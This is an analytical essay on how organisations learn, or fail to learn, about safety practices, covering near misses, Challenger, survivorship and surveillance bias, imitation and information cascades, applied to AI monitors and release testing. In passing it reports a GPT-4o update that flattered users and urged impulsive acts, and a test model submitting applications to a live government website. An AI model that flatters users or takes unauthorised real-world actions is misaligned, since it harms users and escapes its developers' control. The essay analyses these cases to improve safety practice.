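A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. The warning and the good outcome should move confidence in a safeguard in opposite directions. Suppose a firm thinks its safeguard is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. Suppose also that near misses follow 1% of releases with a sturdy safeguard and 10% with a fragile one. After a near miss, the firm should be only about 9% confident that its safeguard is sturdy. The simple learner from earlier, which uses only the fact that no serious harm occurred, would instead raise its confidence from 50% to 55%.

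People often behave more like the simple learner. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people working for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager clearly lower after a failure, but gave similar ratings after a success and after a near miss, when only luck had prevented a failure.

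Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, they gave everyone data on the chance of failure, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. This could be reasonable if the near misses had shown that the equipment was tougher than expected, but the participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The same probability felt less dangerous to them.

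In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such reactions can build up over years. On several flights, hot gas damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected this, but the shuttles came back safely. According to Vaughan, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and flew again, and each safe return helped widen what they counted as acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 a joint failed after launch on a very cold morning, and all seven people aboard *Challenger* died. In Vaughan's view, the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, and no one had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

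Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, and managers overruled them. So at least some people had not come to see the danger as normal.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If everyone's sense of what is acceptable drifts, it would help to set a limit in advance and stop when the damage exceeds it. If managers overrule people who still see the danger, those people need the authority to stop a launch. Organisations may well need both. Tinsley later wrote that when organisations fail to learn from near misses, dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame, but more basic psychological factors also play a part.

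### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, when the numbers were encouraging but its own testers had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

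The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Levitt and March recommend against making several changes at once, and in this case even testing each change separately did not reveal their combined effect.

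Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

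Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. But The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had told the company this version was too sycophantic. It had become the favourite in user trials because people came back to it more often. If that is right, OpenAI released the update despite a specific warning about sycophancy.

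OpenAI wanted a model that was good for its users, but it could measure only whether they liked it. User approval was an intermediate result, like the passed test in the credit assignment example. The company valued that approval and so credited the changes that had produced it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the update, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

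Experiments suggest that people can approve more of a chatbot that has worse effects on them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

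A company comparing the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that gave worse advice. The study measured what people said they intended to do, and it did not test the April version of GPT-4o. But it shows how harmful behaviour can raise a chatbot's ratings.

OpenAI discovered its mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to withdraw it on Monday. Excessive flattery is easy to notice, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. An update with a flaw that users don't notice, or that they enjoy, could keep its good ratings much longer. There had been earlier signs of trouble in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having what they considered incredible conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch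 with reality*).

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over a behaviour problem even when user trials looked good. The second change is probably more valuable, since it could also catch problems that no test covers. But if the next few releases go well, OpenAI's staff will struggle to tell whether the new rules were responsible. They can learn more from the releases that the rules block, if someone checks whether the problem was real.

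### When superstition is cheap insurance

It can still be sensible to keep a practice that nobody has shown to work. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass wastes some energy when the noise is only the wind, but it escapes the occasional cat. Similarly, suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of working and would prevent $10 million of harm a year if it did. It is worth $1 million a year on average, so a firm that can run it for $100,000 a year should do so. If the firm ran ten such monitors and only one worked, it would spend $1 million a year to prevent $10 million of harm.

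Intel has made something like this bet in its chip factories. According to Zollo, when the company builds a new plant, it copies its existing ones exactly, down to the colour of the walls, because its managers aren't sure what makes them so productive. Copying the paint costs almost nothing. The managers also recognize their own uncertainty, so the practice doesn't make them overconfident. And they can measure how many working chips each factory produces, so they can find out fairly soon if a copy has gone wrong.

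The insurance is no longer cheap if it leads a firm to take more risks. Suppose the firm with the unproven monitor feels safe enough to release a riskier model, and this raises its yearly chance of a $1 billion failure from 2% to 2.2%. The extra risk adds nearly $2 million a year in expected losses, about twice what the monitor is worth. An increase of a little over 0.1 percentage points would wipe out the benefit, and few managers could notice so small a change in their own appetite for risk.

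A useless practice can also crowd out a useful one. If a safety team spends most of its time before each release on one test, it has less time for other work that could prevent harm. This loss is easy to overlook because it never appears in a budget, and a firm that is already confident in its test has little reason to look for it.

How long a superstition lasts depends partly on whether anyone tries the alternative. Inside Science describes a model by Abbott and Sherratt in which an animal repeatedly chooses between an option it knows and one it doesn't. Depending on its preferences, the animal may find out that its habit is useless and change, or stay stuck with it. A developer that doubts a monitor is useful could try the alternative by switching it off in a controlled test, where an attack that got through would do no harm.

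People may be less likely to drop a superstition that they learned from someone else. *Behavior and illusions* reports an experiment in which superstitious behaviour was short-lived or declined among people who worked alone, but persisted when participants picked it up from others. The researchers had introduced the behaviour through a person they planted in the group. The sessions were short, which may explain part of the difference. But a company that copies a practice without its history has even less evidence for judging it than the company that invented it, whose staff may remember that they were guessing.

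## Copying the firms that look successful

A company that can't judge a safety practice for itself may copy whatever the most successful companies do. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how the management scholar Jerker Denrell warns students against this. Denrell tells them that all successful executives brush their teeth. Nearly all unsuccessful executives do too, but nobody would learn that by studying only the successful ones.

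Success bias means drawing lessons mainly from successful firms and good outcomes. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) treats it largely as a sampling problem. Failed firms disappear, and books and the business press focus on winners, so observers see fewer failures than occurred. Denrell calls this the undersampling of failure.

### When failed firms disappear

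Suppose 100 firms follow a cautious practice and each earns 1. Another 100 follow a risky practice. Half earn 3, and the other half lose 1 and go out of business.

| | Cautious practice | Risky practice |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Average result of all firms | 1 | 1 |
| Firms still in business | 100 | 50 |
| Average result of the survivors | 1 | 3 |

The two practices do equally well on average, but among surviving firms, the risky one seems to triple performance. It could look better than the cautious practice even if it were worse on average. If the lucky half of the firms using it earned 2 and the unlucky half lost 4, they would lose 1 on average, but the survivors would still earn twice as much as the cautious firms.

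Hearing about some of the failures helps, but not as much as one might hope. If observers learn about a share s of the failed firms, the risky practice in the table appears to earn

(3 − s)/(1 + s)

An observer who hears about half of the failures sees an average of about 1.7. The true average is 1, which only an observer who hears about all of the failures sees.

Denrell argues that this distortion favours practices that tend to make a firm do either very well or very badly, such as putting everything into one project or acting without gathering information first. Among survivors, these practices can look better than spreading the money around or finding out more. Krakovsky gives the example of the popular advice to focus on a single core business. Many successful companies have done so, but so did Kodak and Xerox. Testing a model before release is also a way of gathering information, so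 by the same logic the developers that skip it could look better run, provided that observers no longer see the unlucky ones.

Long survival isn't a reliable sign of skill either. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

### When the firms survive but their failures stay out of sight

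Large AI developers rarely go out of business after a safety failure. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. The company filed to go public the same month, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Denrell's account of firms that vanish after failing therefore fits this industry poorly, but failures can go unseen in other ways.

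A firm can drop a practice and stay in business. Krakovsky notes that companies with unsuccessful strategies often change their approach, which makes information about the old one scarce. For example, 20 developers might buy the same monitor. If it misses a serious attack at five of them and those five quietly replace it, a newcomer who asks the monitor's current users about it will find 15 satisfied customers and hear nothing about the failures.

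Other failures are missing because nobody has noticed or reported them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the Axios report's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of these incidents may turn out to be trivial, but anyone who compared the two companies a month earlier using only public incidents would probably have seen a very small part of the record.

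A developer that checks more carefully for failures can have a worse record even when the checking makes it safer. Suppose one developer spot-checks its logs, while another reads nearly all of them and fixes what it finds, so it has half as many failures. The second developer can still record more failures because it finds a larger share of them.

| | Spot-checks its logs | Reads nearly all its logs |
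|---|---|---|
| Failures that happen | 200 | 100 |
| Share the firm notices | 5% | 80% |
| Failures it knows about | 10 | 80 |
| Failures that stay hidden | 190 | 20 |

If both firms publish every failure they know about, the safer one appears eight times as dangerous. The firm that only spot-checks would look safer as long as it noticed fewer than 40% of its failures. A competitor might then copy the spot-checking firm's habit of not reading logs.

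Epidemiologists call this surveillance bias. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines it as a difference in how often a condition appears that comes from how people detect it rather than from the actual risk. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined blood clots after surgery, using the insurance claims of 954,926 patients at 2,786 American hospitals. For every 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

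Hospitals that scan more may simply have sicker patients. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for differences in risk, though such adjustments are never perfect. They also found that hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%) but had higher clot rates (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate would have tended to avoid the better ones.

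Copying whichever firm reports the most failures would also be a mistake, because finding more problems does not necessarily make anyone safer. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of research on brain-injury patients, gives a clot rate of 5.5% where doctors scanned only patients with a clinical reason, and 20.7% where they scanned everyone in intensive care twice a week. But routine scanning did not reduce the number of clots that reached the lungs, which are the more dangerous kind.

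A firm also knows about fewer of its failures if its staff are unwilling to admit them. In 1996 Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units, expecting to find fewer in the better-led ones. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, reports that recorded error rates were instead higher in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager. Edmondson's explanation was that people in those units were more willing to report errors. Eight units is a small sample, but it would be risky to assume that AI developers are different.

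Something similar has already happened with AI training data. In 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects American reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, received more than 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI. According to the center, Amazon's AI services filed 1.1 million of them. All other companies together filed just over 12,000 reports of such material in training data.

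Amazon's figures could be so much higher than other companies' because it had more abuse material in its data, searched more widely or set a lower threshold for reporting, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which. Other large companies had scanned their data too, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NewsX reports that Amazon deliberately over-reports so as not to miss anything, which can produce many false positives, and NCMEC found nothing it could act on in any of the 1.1 million reports.

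### Three rules for choosing what to copy

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, distinguish three rules that organisations use when they copy each other:

- Frequency imitation means copying what many others do.
- Trait imitation means copying organisations with certain features, such as size or success.
- Outcome imitation means copying whatever seems to have worked well for those who tried it.

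The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a bank needs a monitor for its customer-service chatbot. Most other banks use monitor A, the largest bank uses monitor B, and the banks that use monitor C have had the fewest harmful answers. Frequency imitation leads to A, trait imitation to B and outcome imitation to C. If nobody can count the harmful answers, the bank can't tell that C has the best record.

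Haunschild and Miner tested the rules on 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Each buyer had to choose an investment bank to advise it. They measured each outcome by the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. A low premium is normally good for the buyer. They checked which banks later buyers chose.

Companies used all three rules, and each had its own effect. Buyers more often chose banks whose earlier clients had paid low premiums, but Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997) reports that they learned from other companies' results only when those results were extremely clear. They also kept hiring some banks whose clients had paid high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

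When companies were uncertain about the target's value or a bank's skill, they relied more on how many other firms used the bank. The sources disagree about whether uncertainty also strengthened outcome imitation. Haunschild's 1996 working paper says it did not, the Stanford release says uncertainty weakened it, and the abstract of the published article says uncertainty strengthened some forms of it.

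Learning from outcomes is probably harder for AI developers choosing a test for biological weapons than for companies choosing a bank. A premium is a number that people know soon after the deal. If companies learned from premiums only when the results were very clear, AI developers are unlikely to learn much from disasters that may or may not have been prevented. They can still see how many others use a test and which famous companies are among them, so they can still copy what is common (frequency imitation) or what famous companies do (trait imitation).

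A firm may switch from outcome imitation to copying a particular company without noticing. Suppose it adopts a test because "OpenAI uses this test, and OpenAI hasn't had a catastrophe." As long as no company has had a catastrophe, the same argument works equally well for every test that any company has ever used, so the firm is choosing this one only because of OpenAI's name.

### Why market success is a poor guide to safety

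Companies that want to copy a leader usually have to choose one by visible measures such as revenue, users or benchmark scores. These are poor guides to skill in general and even poorer guides to safety.

The most successful firm is often one that took large risks. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe James March's 1991 model, in which many firms compete for first place. Suppose cautious firms score 10 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and risky firms score 9 on average with a standard deviation of 3. If one of each competes, the cautious firm wins about 62% of the time. With 100 of each, the best cautious firm typically scores around 12.5 and the best risky one around 16.5, so the overall winner is almost always a risky firm, even though risky firms do worse on average.

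Success can also make further success more likely. In a 2012 paper, Denrell and Liu showed that when this effect is present, the very top performers may be less skilled than those just below them. According to Denrell, an extreme result indicates that the effect is strong, not that the performer is exceptionally skilled.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Imagine 1,000 apps whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. For 900 of them, sales match quality. The other 100 are in markets where early luck decides everything, and each sells either 0 or 200. An app that sells 95 therefore has a quality of 95, while apps that sell 200 have an average quality of only 50, because their sales depended entirely on luck. In Denrell and Liu's model, skill always has some effect, but the effect of luck can grow large enough to outweigh it.

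Pop music offers some evidence. Liu and Tsay report on 8,297 acts that appeared in the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. When an act had reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. A record company looking for talent would have done better to sign these acts than those that had reached the top 20.

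Second place isn't always the best place to look. Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, point out that their earlier argument depends on observers not knowing how strong the rich-get-richer effect is. When everyone knows that it is strong, they find that average quality rises with market share, falls in the middle and rises again at the top. A product with a middling share probably had a lucky start but wasn't good enough to grow much further. They found this dip in the ticket sales and viewer ratings of action and adventure films, but not in those of dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas.

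AI probably resembles the second case more, since popular developers attract more money, staff and data. Part of the largest developer's success may be impossible to copy, even though it may well have the best product. Warwick Business School gives the example of Microsoft, which entered the computer market through an introduction to IBM's chairman and then grew as customers became locked in to its software. Another company could copy all of Microsoft's management practices and still lack that introduction.

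These findings concern how well a product does what customers want. Safety is less closely tied to success, because customers can't see most of it. They may even prefer the less safe version, as the trial users of GPT-4o's sycophantic update seem to have done. A developer that skips three months of testing can release its model three months earlier, win customers and use the income to hire better engineers. Until something goes wrong in public, it will look like the company to imitate. Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, pay for a reputation for safety, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

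### Success stories and fads

In 2001 the sociologists David Strang and Michael Macy published a computer model in which firms that are doing badly drop their current practice and adopt one from a top performer. In the model, practices with little or no merit became fads that spread widely and then collapsed, even though every firm was trying to improve its results.

A useless practice could spread this way. Suppose results among 100 firms are pure luck and ten of them use a certain practice. There is a 10% chance that one of those ten will have the best year. If it does, and 40 more firms copy the practice, the chance that next year's top firm also uses it rises to 50%, only because more firms use it.

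Wider adoption also produces more disappointments. If 50 firms adopt a practice, about half will have a below-average year and some of those will drop it, so the fad eventually ends. With a safety practice, few of the 50 may ever see a failure, so a useless practice can stay popular.

Real managers seem to copy in roughly this way. *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) examined managers' reports of their work in benchmarking teams, which look for practices worth borrowing from other companies. The managers started from a problem, cared about performance and drew heavily on success stories. They also paid close attention to firms with prestige, which depended only partly on performance.

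Knowing that success stories are one-sided may not do much to stop people from being misled by them. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to bet on whether a company founded by a college graduate or one founded by a dropout was more likely to reach a value of $1 billion. Before betting, some of them saw five successful companies whose featured founders had graduated. Others saw the same five companies, but the featured co-founders had dropped out.

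Everyone in the analysis had correctly answered questions showing that they knew the examples were selective. Those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout. Most had medium or high confidence in their bets, and many wrote explanations of why education, or the lack of it, would cause success. The participants were online workers betting for a $1 bonus, with little other information. A safety team has more knowledge and more at stake, but it may not have many more examples for catastrophic risks.

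Managers can also describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out. Krakovsky reports Denrell's observation that people call a decision visionary if it ends well and reckless if it ends badly. Whether people call a developer fast or hasty for releasing a model after two weeks of testing might depend on what users happen to do with the model.

### When it makes sense to copy the leader

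Copying successful firms can still be better than the alternatives. Liu and Tsay point out that the most successful are often both luckier and better than the rest, in which case copying them works on average. People also copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. *Don't follow the leader* (Livan, 2019) found in simulations that imitating top performers raised overall welfare, though it also increased inequality and could be self-defeating for the imitators. In Strang and Still's model, copying a prestigious elite also helped firms collectively, but it allowed a wider range of practices to become fads.

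Copying another firm can help even when that firm knows no more than the one copying it. Park and Puranam use computer models in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials* to show that copying can correct some of the faults of learning alone. A firm stuck with the first monitor that went well for it can copy a competitor that happened to start with a different one, and then at least compare the two.

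Leading AI developers probably know more about many safety problems. They can pay for better researchers and larger experiments, and they see more of what users do. If a trick for getting around a safeguard turns up once in ten million conversations, a developer with a billion conversations a month could see it about 100 times a month. A small deployer with 100,000 conversations a month would wait more than eight years, on average, to see it once.

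A firm's status is a useful guide to which firm to copy only to the extent that it correlates with safety knowledge. If we assume for simplicity that the relationship is linear, with correlation r, a firm two standard deviations above average in status should be 2r standard deviations above average in safety knowledge. If r is 0.5, that firm should be one standard deviation better than a typical firm and well worth copying. If r is 0.1, it is hardly better than a firm picked at random, and if r is negative, the random pick is the better choice.

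The correlation should be higher when a firm owes its reputation to safety work that others have checked, such as tests that outside researchers have repeated. A reputation based on sales or on the power of a firm's models is much weaker evidence. The leader's reason for choosing the practice also matters. If it picked a monitor because it was cheap or would please regulators, the leader's expertise played no part in the choice.

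The copying firm also needs to have roughly the same problem as the firm it copies. A monitor tuned to one developer's model may work badly on another's, and a test for a frontier model's skill at cyberattacks may be pointless for a bank's chatbot.

For copying to make sense, the leader must above all have had some way to learn whether the practice works. For common failures, such as a filter that lets insults through, a large developer gets plenty of feedback, so a smaller company would be sensible to copy it. For a safeguard against biological weapons, the leader may have hired better biologists and run better experiments, which is a good reason to take its methods seriously, but it has probably seen no more real attacks than anyone else.

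## How a practice becomes standard without evidence

A safety practice can spread through an industry even if the first firms to adopt it had little idea whether it worked. Each adoption looks like an endorsement, and after a few, a newcomer may trust the endorsements more than its own judgement. An information cascade is a run of adoptions in which each firm follows the earlier ones and ignores its own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can lead a whole group to the wrong choice even when everyone in it reasons correctly.

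### An information cascade, move by move

In a hypothetical example, developers decide one after another whether to adopt a new monitor, which is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each developer runs a private trial that gives the right answer with probability 0.7. Developers can see what earlier ones chose, but not what their trials found.

1. The first developer has only its own trial to go on, so it does what the trial suggests.
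2. The second can infer the first trial's result from the first developer's choice. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both adopted the monitor, the third adopts it too, whatever its own trial found. The first trial must have gone well and the second probably did. Even if the third trial went badly, the third developer should be about 57% confident that the monitor is worth having.
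4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted the monitor anyway, so the third developer's choice tells it nothing new. It faces the same decision as the third and also adopts, as does everyone after it.

Two rejections in a row start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two developers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

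After two developers have chosen, the chance that a cascade has started in the right direction is q(1 + q)/2, and the chance that one has started in the wrong direction is (1 − q)(2 − q)/2. Otherwise the next two developers face the same odds. The chance that the industry eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore

(1 − q)(2 − q) / [q(1 + q) + (1 − q)(2 − q)]

This is about 6% if trials are right 90% of the time, 25% if they are right 70% of the time and 43% if they are right 55% of the time.

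The industry goes wrong because it uses so little of its evidence. If each developer's trial has a 70% chance of being right (q = 0.7), there is a 96% chance that a cascade has started by the time four developers have chosen. Later developers then copy the earlier choices whatever their own trials show. If 101 developers instead shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

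Even after 100 developers in a row have adopted the monitor, an outsider should be only about 75% confident in it, because the last 98 would have adopted it whatever their trials found. Someone who mistook 20 of those adoptions for 20 successful trials would put the odds in the monitor's favour at more than 20 million to one, instead of about three to one.

A slightly better-informed first developer can make the industry less likely to choose correctly. If the first developer's trial is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, all the later developers defer to the first, and the industry is right 71% of the time. If the first developer's trial is right only 69% of the time, the second developer trusts its own trial, which gives later developers more evidence, and the industry is right about 80% of the time.

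Real developers see more of each other's evidence than the model allows, because they publish some of their test results. But those results rarely show whether a test prevented any harm.

### Cascades when the payoffs are invisible

Invisible payoffs bring q, the chance that a developer judges a practice correctly, closer to one half. Suppose that 1% of releases fail with a good monitor and 2% with a poor one, and that a developer judges its monitor good if it sees no failure in ten releases. It will be right about 90% of the time if the monitor is good but only 18% of the time if it is poor, because most runs of ten releases have no failures with either monitor. If good and poor monitors are equally common, the developer is right 54% of the time overall. This falls to 50.5% if it notices only one in ten of the failures that occur.

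In the cascade model, good and poor practices are equally easy to recognise, which isn't true here, so its estimates are only a rough guide. By that model, if trials were right 54% of the time, the industry would have about a 44% chance of settling on the wrong choice.

When payoffs are invisible, firms also miss news that could end a mistaken cascade. A cascade rests on the evidence of only a few early firms, so a single public report can lead the next firm to consider its own trial again. Bikhchandani and colleagues modeled 1,000 people choosing in turn, each with private evidence that was right 75% of the time. Without any public news, they would end up in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public result per 1,000 people would raise this to 86%, and ten would raise it to 98%. If firms hid nine of ten failures that revealed something about a safety practice, the industry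 could learn from only one.

In a New Mexico village, a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the farmers' old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, but fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

Doctors took much longer to change their minds about removing children's tonsils. For decades surgeons performed the operation more or less routinely on millions of children, without controlled studies to support it. Most of the operations were unnecessary, and some children died. In 1938 the rate in some English regions was half the national average and in others three times the average, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this looks like a set of local cascades. Children usually recovered after the operation, and nobody could see whether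 they would have been just as healthy without it.

### Copying for the sake of legitimacy

The pattern has other possible explanations. Doctors may have removed tonsils because their teachers did, or because parents expected it. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike:

- Coercion comes from governments and from others that an organisation depends on. California, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.
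- Professional norms spread when people with similar training and careers bring the same ideas of good work to different employers, as safety researchers do.
- Copying under uncertainty happens when an organisation doesn't know what to do and imitates one that seems to.

The third pressure resembles a cascade, but DiMaggio and Powell's account doesn't require anyone to be looking for the practice that works best. Organisations also adopt practices to gain legitimacy, which means being accepted by others as proper and trustworthy. John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that legitimacy brings an organisation resources and helps it survive, whether or not the practice improves its work.

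A deployer can therefore have good reason to adopt a practice that doesn't improve safety. If a monitor costs $100,000 a year and a customer worth $1 million a year insists on it, the deployer should buy it even if it never stops an attack. Proof that the monitor is useless won't change that decision unless it also persuades the customer to stop insisting.

A practice adopted for legitimacy is harder to dislodge than one spread by a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people punish those who deviate, conformity grows stronger as more join in. A cascade doesn't strengthen this way, because later adoptions add no information, so a little new information can still overturn it. If an industry learns that a practice is useless and keeps it anyway, it probably has some reason other than a mistaken belief.

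Meyer and Rowan also argued that organisations separate their formal structure from their daily work. A developer could publish a rule for pausing dangerous projects and then never consult it. Outsiders who saw the developer fail might conclude that pausing rules don't work, even though the developer had never used its own.

These theories can make the trend towards sameness look more inevitable than it is. Beckert (2010) argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that sociologists have focused too much on how organisations and institutions become alike and neglected how they grow apart.

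### What an industry loses when everyone does the same thing

Once most developers use a practice, wider adoption makes it harder to test, because fewer releases go without it. In an industry that makes 60 releases a year, it takes 77 years to tell a practice with a 1% failure rate from one with a 2% rate, even if releases are split evenly between them. If the better practice spreads to 95% of releases, it takes about 525 years. At 99% it takes more than 2,500 years, and at 100% the comparison is impossible.

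Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may avoid some of this loss if its first members choose without seeing what the others chose. If each developer's trial is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent developers is right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for a cascade. The five lose very little by choosing independently, because in a cascade the second developer is right no more often than the first, and the third is right only about 74% of the time.

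Common-cause failures also become more likely when developers use the same practice, because they share its faults. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance per year that a serious attack gets past their monitor. If the failures are independent, all six fail in the same year about once in a trillion years. But suppose a tenth of each developer's failures come from a fault in a component that all six use. Then they all fail together about once in 1,000 years, a billion times more often.

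The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases, but six failures at once may be much worse than six at different times. An attacker who has found a way past one monitor can use it against the rest, and customers can't avoid the problem by switching to another developer. Developers may also depend on the same outside vendor, as in some of the test breaches of 2026.

Safeguards inside a single firm can also fail together because they share a weakness. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. If the second is built on the same model as the first and misses the same attacks, 10% still get through, although the firm appears to have two layers of defence.

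One advantage of sharing a practice is that if six developers have the same fault, any of them might find it, and one repair can then fix it for everyone. This works only if the developer that finds the fault tells the others.

### When copying improves results

Economists and biologists have also worked out when copying helps. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for the best simple rule for someone who can see one other person's choice and how well it turned out. The rule he arrived at is never to copy anyone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference. If all payoffs lie between a lowest value L and a highest value H, a firm that earned x and sees another earn y, where y is higher, should switch with probability

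(y − x)/(H − L)

A firm that earned 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and sees another earn 70 should therefore switch with 30% probability. If everyone in a group follows the rule, the group's average payoff is expected to rise or hold steady, whatever the choices are. In a large group, better choices gradually replace worse ones.

Schlag shows that copying anyone who did better can lead everyone to the worse choice, because this rule ignores how much better they did. Suppose a firm earns 100 in a normal year and 0 if it suffers a serious failure. Without a certain safety practice, failures occur in 20% of years, so the average is 80. The practice costs 10 and prevents every failure, so a firm using it always earns 90. A firm without the practice still earns more in 80% of years, and a group that always copies whoever did better will end up abandoning it.

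Schlag's rule works well in this case. A firm with the practice that sees another earn 100 switches only 10% of the time, while a firm that has just failed and sees another earn 90 switches 90% of the time. The practice spreads because, when two firms with different choices compare results, the firm with the practice has an 8% chance of dropping it (0.8 × 10%) and the firm without it has an 18% chance of adopting it (0.2 × 90%).

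The rule depends on firms seeing what everyone actually earned. If they notice only one failure in ten, firms without the practice seem to fail in 2% of years instead of 20%. The chance that a firm drops the practice rises to 9.8%, and the chance that one adopts it falls to 1.8%. In this example, the best rule for copying spreads the worse choice whenever firms notice fewer than half of the failures.

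Copying also depends on someone else finding things out. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagines a species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps put effort into learning about their surroundings directly, while others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes no effort. Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of them copy someone with up-to-date information. As copying spreads, the information gets older, and if everyone copies, nobody notices when the world changes.

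In the same model applied to firms, the right safety practice is worth 100 to a firm and the wrong one costs it 100, so a blind guess is worth nothing on average. Finding the right practice by testing costs 40. Each year, new AI models have a 10% chance of making old knowledge useless.

| Share of firms that copy | Payoff to a firm that tests | Payoff to a firm that copies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
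| 10% | 60 | 89 | 63 |
| 50% | 60 | 82 | 71 |
| 83% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 95% | 60 | 31 | 32 |

Firms will keep switching from testing to copying as long as copying works better for them, until about 83% of them copy. At that point the average firm does no better than if nobody had ever copied, a result known as Rogers's paradox. The industry would do better if fewer firms copied, but then each firm still testing could gain by copying instead.

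*Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes copying first, then learning for oneself if the copied behaviour turns out badly. But a firm can do this only if it can tell that the behaviour has turned out badly. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on how social learning evolves, illustrates this with wild mushrooms. Eating the ones a neighbour eats is safer than trying others, provided the neighbour hasn't fallen sick or died.

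Rogers assumes that testing always gives the right answer. If testing is right only 54% of the time, it is worth about 8 to a firm but still costs 40, so the firm would do better to guess. No firm would then test, and they would all be copying guesses.

### Forty years of changing passwords

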